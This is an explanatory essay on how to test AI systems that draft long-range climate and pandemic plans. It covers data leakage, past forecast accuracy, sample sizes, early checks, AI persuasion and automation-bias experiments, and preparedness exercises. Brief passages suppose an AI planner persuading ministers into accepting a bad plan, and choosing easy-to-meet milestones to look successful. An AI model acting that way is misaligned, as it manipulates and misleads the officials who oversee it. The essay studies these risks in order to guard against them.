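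Language models also gain an advantage from leakage, which means that a test's answers are in their training data. The training data of recent models includes years of writing about Covid-19, so a model may already have learned which measures worked and when the waves came.

The officials were also pursuing more goals. A governor who accepted some hospital admissions to keep schools open may have made the choice she intended, but she would score worse in a comparison that counts only admissions.

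The real decisions may still have been poor. Officials often acted late, and a program that reviews the figures every week, unaffected by press coverage, might well act sooner. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give the program only the figures published by the time of each decision and test its choices in a simulator it had not been trained on.

### When people stop complying

All four studies simplify how people respond to restrictions. In the mayor's city, setting G to 0.7 reduces the reproduction number from 2 to 0.88, and the epidemic shrinks. If people tire of the rules and the effect of restrictions falls by a quarter, the same setting gives a reproduction number of 1.16, and the epidemic grows. The mayor would then need to raise G above 0.83, which might tire people further. Training a planner only in simulations with steady compliance gives it no incentive to save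 strict measures for when they matter most.

Leaving out voluntary caution creates the opposite error, overstating the importance of government action. In the mayor's city, the best planner cut infections by half when residents took no precautions of their own, but only by about a third when they did. People who stay home because their neighbours are ill prevent some of the infections that, in a simpler simulation, only the planner's measures would prevent.

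EpiWorld may reflect some public fatigue, since its records cover most of 2021. But those records cannot show how people would respond to combinations of measures that no state had tried, or to a disease that mainly killed children. Memon and colleagues list fatigue and political limits among the problems a live system would face.

### Preparing over decades

These planners look weeks or months ahead, while the UK's pandemic strategy pays for a biosecurity centre that should be fully operational in 2038. Running longer simulations would not be enough to plan for preparedness, which involves different decisions. The English programs fix the point at which the health service collapses at 5,000 intensive-care beds. The American simulator uses a fixed method to calculate how quickly each state detects infections, and the mayor's restrictions always have the same effect. A government preparing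 for the next pandemic spends years trying to change these quantities by training nurses, building laboratories and earning enough trust that people follow advice.

Data on pandemics are also much scarcer. EpiWorld's training period covers roughly 2,000 weekly records from the states, while the UK has had six major pandemics since 1900. A program can be trained on thousands of simulated pandemics, but someone has to decide how often they occur, how they spread and whom they kill.

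Most preparations also go unused. If the chance of a pandemic is 5% a year and a stock of masks lasts five years, there is a 77% chance that the masks will expire unused. To stay prepared for 20 years, the government would have to buy the stock four times, and it would face one pandemic on average. Because a pandemic is unlikely in any given year, a minister who cancels one of these purchases will probably look prudent for years.

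Researchers have used conventional optimisation on parts of this problem. In *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics* (2017), Hsin-Chan Huang and colleagues worked with a public health agency in Texas to calculate how many ventilators to store and where. Local storage performed better in their model, even though centrally stored ventilators can be sent wherever they are needed. Severe flu tends to hit every part of the state at once, so there is little to gain from moving machines around, and the team assumed that treatment with centrally stored ventilators would succeed slightly less often.

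In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan estimated the value of keeping vaccine factories ready. They proposed spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterward, enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. They put the expected net benefit at over $400 billion. The estimate depends on how often pandemics occur and on the discount rate. It also assumes that governments keep paying $5 billion a year, even through decades without a pandemic.

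Both studies concern things planners can count. Trust is harder to include because it depends on how a government behaves both during and between pandemics, and nobody has a reliable equation for how a broken promise in one decade affects compliance in the next.

Programs that plan epidemic responses could still help with preparedness. A stockpile or a testing network could be tried out in thousands of simulated pandemics, with a system like EpiWorld choosing the measures in each one. This would show which preparations fail against which pathogens, much as robust decision making does. But the simulations would have to include the delays of a real government. If ministers act a week later than the program would, early infections could be eight times as high at the growth rate in the earlier examples, and supplies that were ample in the simulation could run out in the first wave.

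## Past plans and forecasts checked against what happened

No AI system has written a thirty-year plan that is old enough to judge, but researchers have checked some of the long-range forecasts made by people. Their accuracy varied greatly by subject. Climate scientists in the 1970s projected global warming decades ahead with fair accuracy, while energy modellers around 2010 badly misjudged the cost of solar power only ten years ahead.

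### Warming projections since 1970

A climate model takes future emissions as an input, so its temperature projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, separated these two errors. It compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, over periods of 16 to 40 years. Ten matched the observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

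To test the physics alone, they calculated how strongly each model responded to a given push:

response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT is the warming in °C, and ΔF is the change in forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. Doubling the CO2 in the air adds 3.7 watts, so the warming per doubling is 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF. Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming from 2.0 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.75°C from 1.5 watts. The projected warming was a third too high, but the warming per doubling is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics was right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

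The best-known miss is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, which overestimated warming over the next 29 years by about 54%. Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of the error to its assumptions about emissions, particularly of methane and of halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Governments had agreed in a 1987 treaty to limit those refrigerants and later tightened the limits, but Hansen had not foreseen how well the treaty would work. His model responded to forcing about as strongly as the real climate did.

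The record of 14 passes out of 17 is a little less impressive than it looks. A projection with a wide error range passes the test easily. Several models from the 1970s also got the temperature right partly by luck, because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm up and left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, and these errors cancelled out. All 17 projections are of global average temperature, but a planner deciding where to build a reservoir needs rainfall projections for one river basin.

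### The price of solar power

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams produced the projections with integrated assessment models. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 by 2020 at the average projected rate, but cost $20 at the actual rate.

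The modellers called these figures projections under stated assumptions, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single projection, but it doesn't explain why all 2,905 missed in the same direction. Way and colleagues blame two kinds of limit that modellers had imposed, a minimum cost for solar and a maximum rate at which it could be built. Modellers used these limits because a model that minimizes costs using known future prices would otherwise produce plans that build solar plants faster than is physically or socially plausible.

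Forecasters also faced social pressure. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts who forecast an 80% fall within ten years risked ridicule. Forecasts that came directly from experts also underestimated the pace of change, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) argues that cost projections still lag behind the market. A language model trained on this literature could easily reproduce its caution.

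A much simpler method did better. Wright's law relates the cost of a technology to the total amount ever produced:

cost = a × (total production)^(−b)

With b = 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. A forecast published in 2010 using this rule came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the models' projections. Way and colleagues also describe a wider test of the method, with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. Each forecast used only data from before its date and extended up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted.

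However, when Way and colleagues tested the rule on solar, wind and batteries, they used the amounts that manufacturers actually went on to produce. The tests show that the rule can predict cost when future production is already known, but production depends partly on subsidies, trade disputes and planning permission. The rule also helps only with technologies that are already getting cheaper. Way and colleagues report that carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use and that nuclear power has become more expensive. A planner therefore has much better grounds for expecting cheap batteries in 2045 than cheap carbon removal.

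### Policies that cut emissions

Costs can fall without emissions falling, so a climate plan also needs policies that work. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked back at about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. Instead of picking policies and measuring their effects, they looked for sudden drops in emissions and then asked which policies might explain them:

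1. For each country and each of four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport), a statistical model predicted emissions from economic output, population, weather and long-term trends, using other countries as a comparison.
2. A machine learning method considered a possible lasting drop in every country and year, and kept only those that the data strongly supported.
3. The researchers searched a policy database for measures adopted or tightened within two years of each drop.

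They found 69 large drops in emissions between 2000 and 2020, averaging 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70% of the matched drops coincided with two or more policies. For example, emissions from British electricity dropped in 2015 and 2016, after the government had set a minimum carbon price in 2013, introduced support for renewables, tightened air pollution standards and announced the closure of coal plants. INET Oxford's *Our climate policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded* reports that the method found no large drop in any other British sector.

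The study does not show that the other policies failed, because its method detects only drops of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London calls the study the most sophisticated to date but objects that it misses thousands of smaller efforts that build on one another. The matching in the last step is also fairly weak evidence that the policies caused the drops. The 1,500 policies average about nine per sector in each country over 25 years, so even a date chosen at random would often have a policy within two years of it.

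The study is still useful for judging a new plan. It covered four sectors in each of 41 countries, or 164 cases, and found 69 large drops in emissions over two decades. A plan that depends on large drops in buildings, transport and industry within the same ten years requires something few countries have managed. Anyone can make this comparison as soon as an AI system delivers its draft.

### Why physics was easier to forecast

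Publishing a forecast does not change the physics of how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Averaging over the whole planet and several decades also cancels out much of the year-to-year variation. A modeller in 1975 could therefore get useful results from a few equations, provided that someone else supplied the emissions figures.

People respond to forecasts and to each other. If a government announces that solar power will be cheap, firms build factories, and the factories make it cheaper. A warning about the ozone layer can lead to a treaty that prevents the predicted damage. Technology costs are probably easier to predict than politics because thousands of firms contribute to them, so one firm's failure has little effect. A change of government can depend on a few thousand votes, and it affects every part of a plan at once.

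A climate plan combines all three. An AI system may be able to predict the warming from a given emissions path very well and the cost of batteries quite well, but hardly be able to predict whether a car mandate will survive three elections. Accurate warming forecasts are no reason to trust its forecast about the mandate.

### Scoring countries on preparedness

Pandemic planners had something like a forecast in the Global Health Security Index, which was first published in 2019 and scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Within about a year, both had some of the highest reported death tolls in the world, and early studies found that countries rated as better prepared had generally reported more cases and deaths.

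Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, argued that those studies had compared the wrong numbers. Countries that test more people report more deaths, and rich countries tend to have older populations. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, so they had an interest in the result, but both objections are sound. For 183 countries, the researchers divided excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (deaths above the normal level) by the number expected if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at American rates. A country with 30,000 excess deaths, where American rates imply 20,000, would have a ratio of 1.5.

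Countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths before the adjustment for age (a correlation of 0.11) but fewer after it (−0.39). Allowing for national income, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra five points on the index. The results were nearly identical with the 2019 edition of the index, so they cannot be due to its compilers adjusting the scores after seeing how countries coped.

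The result depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute in Seattle. With estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. Many countries lack complete death records, so all three sets of estimates rely partly on models. Only one part of the index, the "risk environment", was associated with lower mortality in all three. It covers factors such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure, which a health ministry can do little to change.

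In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided much of the problem with death counts by using 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers compared countries only within the advanced or emerging group, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mostly reflects the general capacity of richer states. That seems the likelier explanation, though a modest benefit from preparation could also be hard to detect in smaller groups of countries with similar scores.

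An AI planner rewarded for maximizing a country's score on the index might not improve survival, because researchers still dispute whether the two are linked, even over one or two years. A country can also score well despite one decisive weakness. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the United States ranked first on the index but only 41st of 57 high-income countries for low mortality.

### A plan for the wrong disease

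Britain's second place rested partly on the government's 2011 pandemic strategy, which dealt with influenza. The government stated in it that officials could adapt the strategy to other diseases, such as the coronavirus SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* concludes that the strategy was outdated and too inflexible to adapt when Covid-19 arrived. The inquiry's first full report, *Module 1* (2024), also covers how the government came to abandon the strategy. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the inquiry found that the country had prepared for the "wrong pandemic" and that better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage.

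Officials had considered other diseases but expected them to do little harm. In its 2017 register of national risks, the government estimated the likely toll of a new infectious disease at several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 arrived three years later and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight. Influenza caused most of the pandemics of the twentieth century, and a planner with money for one scenario would sensibly have chosen it. But SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012 had already shown that coronaviruses could spread between countries and kill a large share of the people they infected. Even without predicting Covid-19, officials should have asked what would happen if the next disease spread before people felt ill and had no drug or vaccine, which is the kind of question robust decision making is supposed to raise.

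An AI system might have prompted that question, since a program can test a strategy against hundreds of hypothetical pathogens. It might equally have reproduced the official view if it had been trained mainly on official plans. The inquiry also criticized the advice that ministers received and the number and complexity of the bodies responsible for planning, and better analysis alone would not have fixed either problem.

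### Experts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in a 2005 book that experts on politics and economics did little better than chance on questions three to five years ahead. He later studied forecasts of things that change slowly, which give experts a better chance. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer forecast periods on topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

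That last finding suggests that short-range forecasts might help test AI for long-range planning. A system with no advantage over an ordinary forecaster on a topic one year ahead probably won't have one 25 years ahead. But the comparison covers few topics, and a short-range advantage may fade over longer periods.

Few other old forecasts can be tested. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, includes a testable one from 1980, which put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was only about 3% too high after 20 years. Many others were too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that a government that measured a quantity reliably when a forecast was made may no longer do so when the forecast date arrives.

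Debating a forecast is a poor substitute for checking it against what happened. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and skilled generalists discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. A panel of experts reviewing an AI system's plan for 2060 might also finish as divided as it began.

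### AI forecasts over weeks and months

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting the near future. ForecastBench, a public test started in 2024, compares language models with human forecasters on events that have not yet happened. Its questions cover dates from a week to ten years ahead, but no result can yet cover much more than two years. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the organisers reported scores of 0.081 for experienced human forecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. They projected from the trend that the models would catch up around the end of 2026.

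In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and programs. The best AI entry had come eighth in summer 2025. The questions cover politics, economics and other news, and resolve within the few months each tournament lasts.

In epidemics, the results cover an even shorter time:

- **AI-written software, up to about three weeks ahead.** In 2025 Google researchers described a system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, scores it on past data and keeps rewriting the most promising versions. In a replay of the 2024–25 season, 14 of its programs predicted Covid-19 hospital admissions in American states better than the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses.
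- **PandemicLLM, one and three weeks ahead.** Hongru Du and colleagues adapted a language model to read case data together with written information on policies and new variants. It predicted whether hospitalisations in each state would rise or fall, and how steeply. They reported in 2025 that it outperformed existing models.

These systems could improve the warnings that officials receive, and three weeks' notice is very useful to a hospital. But they provide little information about what will happen over decades. Forecasters of next month's admissions can rely on the fact that most of the people who will be ill are already infected or close to someone who is, and they have no comparable information about a pandemic in 2045.

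### Leakage

The obvious way to test an AI planner over a long period is a hindcast, which forecasts a past period using only information available before it began. Way and colleagues could do this for Wright's law because the rule has only a few numbers to set, and they could set them using data from before each forecast date. Hindcasts are unreliable for a large language model because of leakage, meaning that its training data can include the period it is asked to forecast. A model trained in 2025 and asked to write a pandemic plan "as of December 2019" would have to ignore five years of later training data, and nobody has a reliable way to make it do so.

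If the model recommends stockpiling masks, expanding laboratory testing and protecting care homes, the plan alone does not show whether it was based on evidence available in 2019 or on what the inquiry said in 2024. Even a plan that never mentions Covid-19 may give coronaviruses more attention than a forecaster in 2019 would have, because so many of the model's training documents discuss them.

Answers can also leak in from outside the training data. Daniel Paleka and colleagues described several ways this can happen in a 2025 paper on evaluating language model forecasters. A search engine restricted to old pages may still return pages that have since been edited, or may rank pages in a way that reflects later events. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. If a tester in 2026 already knows the answer to whether something will happen by 2040, that answer must be yes, because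 a "no" would not be certain until 2040.

Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem. Because modellers sometimes tune their models to the past temperatures they later use as a test, Hausfather and colleagues checked only the years after publication. AI developers can do the same by fixing a model, recording its forecasts and waiting, although this is slow. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a certain date. But a model trained on text up to 2005 would have far less to learn from than current models, so its failures would be weak evidence about how well current models forecast.

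### How many outcomes a test needs

Waiting would be easier to accept if a few results were enough. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions that a coin would get right half the time, and claims to get 70% right. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of crediting a system that is only guessing, and an 80% chance of recognising one that really is right 70% of the time. The number of questions needed is approximately

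n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37

The system would have to get at least 24 of the 37 right. The tester would need about 153 questions to detect a 60% hit rate, which could still be worth billions to a government.

Long-term plans produce outcomes slowly. Britain has completed three five-year carbon budgets, and completing 37 would take 185 years. At one major pandemic every two decades, observing 37 pandemics would take more than 700 years. A tester could use many countries or ask many questions about one decade, but those outcomes would not be independent. For example, a war that raises gas prices affects heat pumps, steel and electricity in every country that imports gas.

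By a standard formula, n outcomes with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 37 outcomes are equivalent to about eight independent ones. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million questions about the same decade would be equivalent to no more than ten. To reach the equivalent of 37, a tester would need at least four decades, even if each decade were independent of the others.

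Testers learn more from each outcome when they score probabilities or quantities instead of marking forecasts right or wrong. If solar costs were forecast to fall by 2.6% a year and they fall by 15%, a tester can measure how far off the forecast was. This kind of scoring doesn't remove the correlation, however, so nobody should expect a convincing record of ten-year forecasts from any current AI system before the 2040s, and probably not until much later.

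### What planners can check early

Planners don't have to wait for the final result, because a plan depends on many things that should happen sooner.

| Check | Climate example | Epidemic example | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim milestone | Heat pumps fitted each year | Share of hospitals with upgraded ventilation | Whether progress continues after the easy cases |
| Sub-forecast | Gas price in 12 months | Staff turnover in public laboratories next year | Whether accuracy lasts beyond a few years |
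| Component test | Running the heating plan in one town | Delivering masks to 200 care homes without notice | Whether the parts work together on a national scale |
| Pre-registered trigger | Tighter rules if car sales miss a set level | Extra orders if the stockpile falls below a set size | Whether ministers obey it when it is costly |

To meet the British heat pump target, installations would have to grow by 37% a year, to roughly 71,000 in 2026 and 98,000 in 2027. At 2025's growth rate of 7%, they would reach only about 56,000 and 60,000. The difference should be clear by early 2028, a decade before the Seventh Carbon Budget period begins. If planners record the yearly figures in advance, they can't later claim that a slow start was always part of the plan.

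The most direct way to test an AI system is to check the smaller forecasts within its plan. Before ministers see the plan, the developers would have to freeze the version of the system that wrote it and deposit a list of perhaps 200 dated predictions with an independent body. For each prediction, the body would also record a forecast from a simple trend line and one from the government's own analysts. After two years, it could check whether the system had been more accurate than either on energy prices, construction times or hospital staffing. The predictions would still be correlated, but if the trend line was more accurate on most of them, there would be little reason to trust the system's forecasts for 2050.

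The list should include the plan's most important assumptions, even the boring ones. Otherwise, a system could build a good record on easy questions, such as whether a published budget will take effect, while the whole plan depends on carbon removal that nobody has tested. Rewarding the system for hitting milestones could also lead it to choose targets that are easy to reach.

Early checks are also limited because nobody can observe what a rejected plan would have achieved, and if ministers adopt an AI system's plan and emissions fall, the fall might have happened anyway. Introducing a measure in some regions before others gives a fair comparison, similar to the one Stechemesser and colleagues reconstructed after the event. This works for grants and training schemes but not for a national carbon price, and a country cannot try two strategies on the same pandemic.

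Failing an early check is therefore more informative than passing one. If an AI planner is badly wrong about the next two years, officials have good reason to doubt its forecasts for the next thirty. Accurate two-year forecasts show them only that its account of the present is sound. Britain's 2011 influenza strategy could have met every milestone for stocks of antiviral drugs, and the country would still have been short of tests in March 2020.

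## Experiments, exercises and surveys with people

Early checks on a plan take a year or two, and ministers usually have to approve the plan before the results arrive, relying on their own reading of it and on their advisers. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues note in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* that in a pandemic, elected officials with little public health training may have to make the most important decisions. An AI system could help such officials find the weaknesses in a plan, but it could also persuade them to approve a bad one.

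### Persuasion by AI and by experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems change people's minds about policy more effectively than skilled humans do. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

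| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they then saw what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

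The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Because the limit changed both length and speed, the experiment can't separate their effects.

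Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

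### A minister reading an AI's case for its own plan

This fading of persuasive effects would give a minister little protection. MPs vote on a carbon budget on a single day, and the law stays in force after the arguments for it no longer persuade people. A health minister may have only a few hours to decide whether to close schools.

Ministers have advantages over the participants, who had no advisers, no rival department arguing the other side and no responsibility for the result. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade. A system that drafts a plan has no such instruction, but a developer who rewarded it whenever ministers accepted its plans would be training it to persuade them.

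The experiment still gives officials a reason not to trust a plan just because it is packed with facts. Such a plan looks thorough, but an AI system can supply facts very easily. Checking 37 claims at ten minutes each would take a person more than six hours. A department could limit the length of an AI system's case, require a short list of the assumptions the plan depends on, and have people who did not write the plan check each one.

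### Following wrong advice

People can also accept bad advice when nobody is trying to persuade them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research from aviation, medicine and the military showing that people skip their own checks most often when they are under mental strain. It adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

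Trained people are sometimes better at rejecting wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy cases, where people had a good chance of seeing the mistake themselves, the cadets still followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public 18.2%.

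Doctors are closer to the staff of a health department. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, and the group whose advice contained none scored about 85%. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 percentage points. Every doctor received AI advice, so the experiment does not show whether bad advice was worse than none.

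The most direct test with officials, published in 2023, found no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a hypothetical decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This suggests that they don't defer to algorithms in particular, but they might still trust both kinds of advice too readily. The study also took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary.

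*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments, helps to explain the mixed results. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks like those in their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

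Officials reviewing a national plan should therefore be more careful than online workers. Their task is also harder, because a cadet can look at the picture again and a doctor can order another test, but nobody can look up how many heat pumps a country will install in 2038. Experience with other plans is only a rough guide to whether a new one will work.

### Help and criticism from AI

Other experiments found that AI improves people's judgement. In a study first released in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events with help from a language model. Their forecasts were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group using a weaker model that gave no direct forecasting help. Even a version of the assistant instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before improved people's forecasts, at least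 on questions that had answers within weeks.

AI advice can be safer when a second model argues against it. In experiments published by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, people answered questions about a story they could not read. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers and could support them with verified quotations. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. They also did better when they heard both sides than when a single model argued for one answer. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that criticism written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries, including flaws that other people had added to mislead them.

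A department could use the same arrangement for a climate plan. One system would defend the plan and another would attack it, and both would have to quote the statute, budget or progress report behind each claim. This should work well for claims about the present, such as how many installers the country has, but less well for claims about 2045, because there is no text to quote. The critic should also be a different model from the drafter, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes, as they probably did in the experiment with the simulated mayor.

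Adding a person to an AI system does not guarantee a better decision. A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do worse in tasks that required a decision and better in tasks that required creating something. Officials might therefore gain more from an AI system when drafting options than when choosing between them. However, most of the tasks were short, and a team that works on a plan for a year has time to learn where its system goes wrong.

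### What a simulated outbreak measures

Pandemic planners can already test plans with people through preparedness exercises. In the simplest kind, a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency and say what they would do. DVIDS's *NMRTC Twentynine Palms conducts influenza pandemic tabletop exercise to bolster emergency readiness* (2026) describes one at a US Navy medical command in California, where staff discussed a bird flu that had begun to spread between people. They recognised when they had to alert the commander, and realised that they might be unable to send patients to nearby hospitals because a pandemic would fill those too.

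In a discussion, people describe what they know they should do, which may differ from what they do on a busy day. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* reports that researchers in the United States sent actors with symptoms of bird flu to health facilities without warning. Staff screened for symptoms in 93% of cases but asked about exposure to bird flu in only 10%, though most of them would probably have remembered to ask in a discussion.

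Britain ran a much larger exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It was a Tier 1 exercise, meaning a national one in which ministers take part and the government's emergency committee meets (NHS England, *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*). The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 4th November 2025*, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants dealt with its emergence on 18 September, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. A minister told the House of Lords that thousands of people had taken part and that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow in summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 15th January 2026*, 2026).

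The government has promised a full report by winter 2026. The early findings, which the UK government included in its preparedness strategy, are mostly about coordination:

- Officials, particularly in local bodies, needed to know more clearly who decides what.
- Departments needed to agree which front-line workers should get protective equipment first.
- The government needed to understand better how measures such as isolation affect people and society, including effects it does not intend.
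- Earlier work on which emergency powers ministers might need proved valuable.

No compartmental model would have produced these useful findings. But participants had three weeks between exercise days, long enough for early infections to multiply about 540-fold at the growth rate used in earlier examples. No one in an exercise loses income, misses a funeral or faces angry voters, so the organisers have to guess how long the public would comply. A single enterovirus scenario also provides little evidence about mosquito-borne diseases.

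Exercises can reveal problems that governments then leave unfixed. In February 2016, British officials rehearsed an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS in Exercise Alice and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that became urgent four years later. Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for pandemic flu the same year, produced 22 detailed lessons, according to an official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020.

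### A blind comparison of plans

Organisers could test an AI-written plan in the same way, since they need only a document and people to follow it. Officials used Pegasus to test a draft response plan for respiratory pandemics. To learn whether AI improves planning, however, they would have to compare plans from different kinds of author:

1. Teams of officials, AI systems, and officials working with AI each write several plans from the same evidence, with the same budget and a limit on length.
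2. An editor puts all the plans into one format and removes any sign of who wrote them.
3. Experienced planners score each plan and predict how well it will perform.
4. After the plans are final, a separate group writes the scenarios and keeps them secret. One might combine an insect-borne disease with a cyberattack on laboratories.
5. The organisers assign response teams to plans at random and run the scenarios without notice. They record how long decisions take, what runs out and how many people die in the simulation, using rules they fixed beforehand.
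6. They compare the planners' scores with the results.

The last step would show directly whether experts can tell a sound plan from a persuasive one. If they prefer the AI plans and those plans then fail more often, a minister should give little weight to how good an AI plan looks. Keeping the scenarios secret also reduces leakage, because a language model may have been trained on reports of past exercises. The organisers should run some trials with only the written plan and others with the AI system available to revise it. Otherwise they might credit the plan with improvements that the system made during the simulated emergency.

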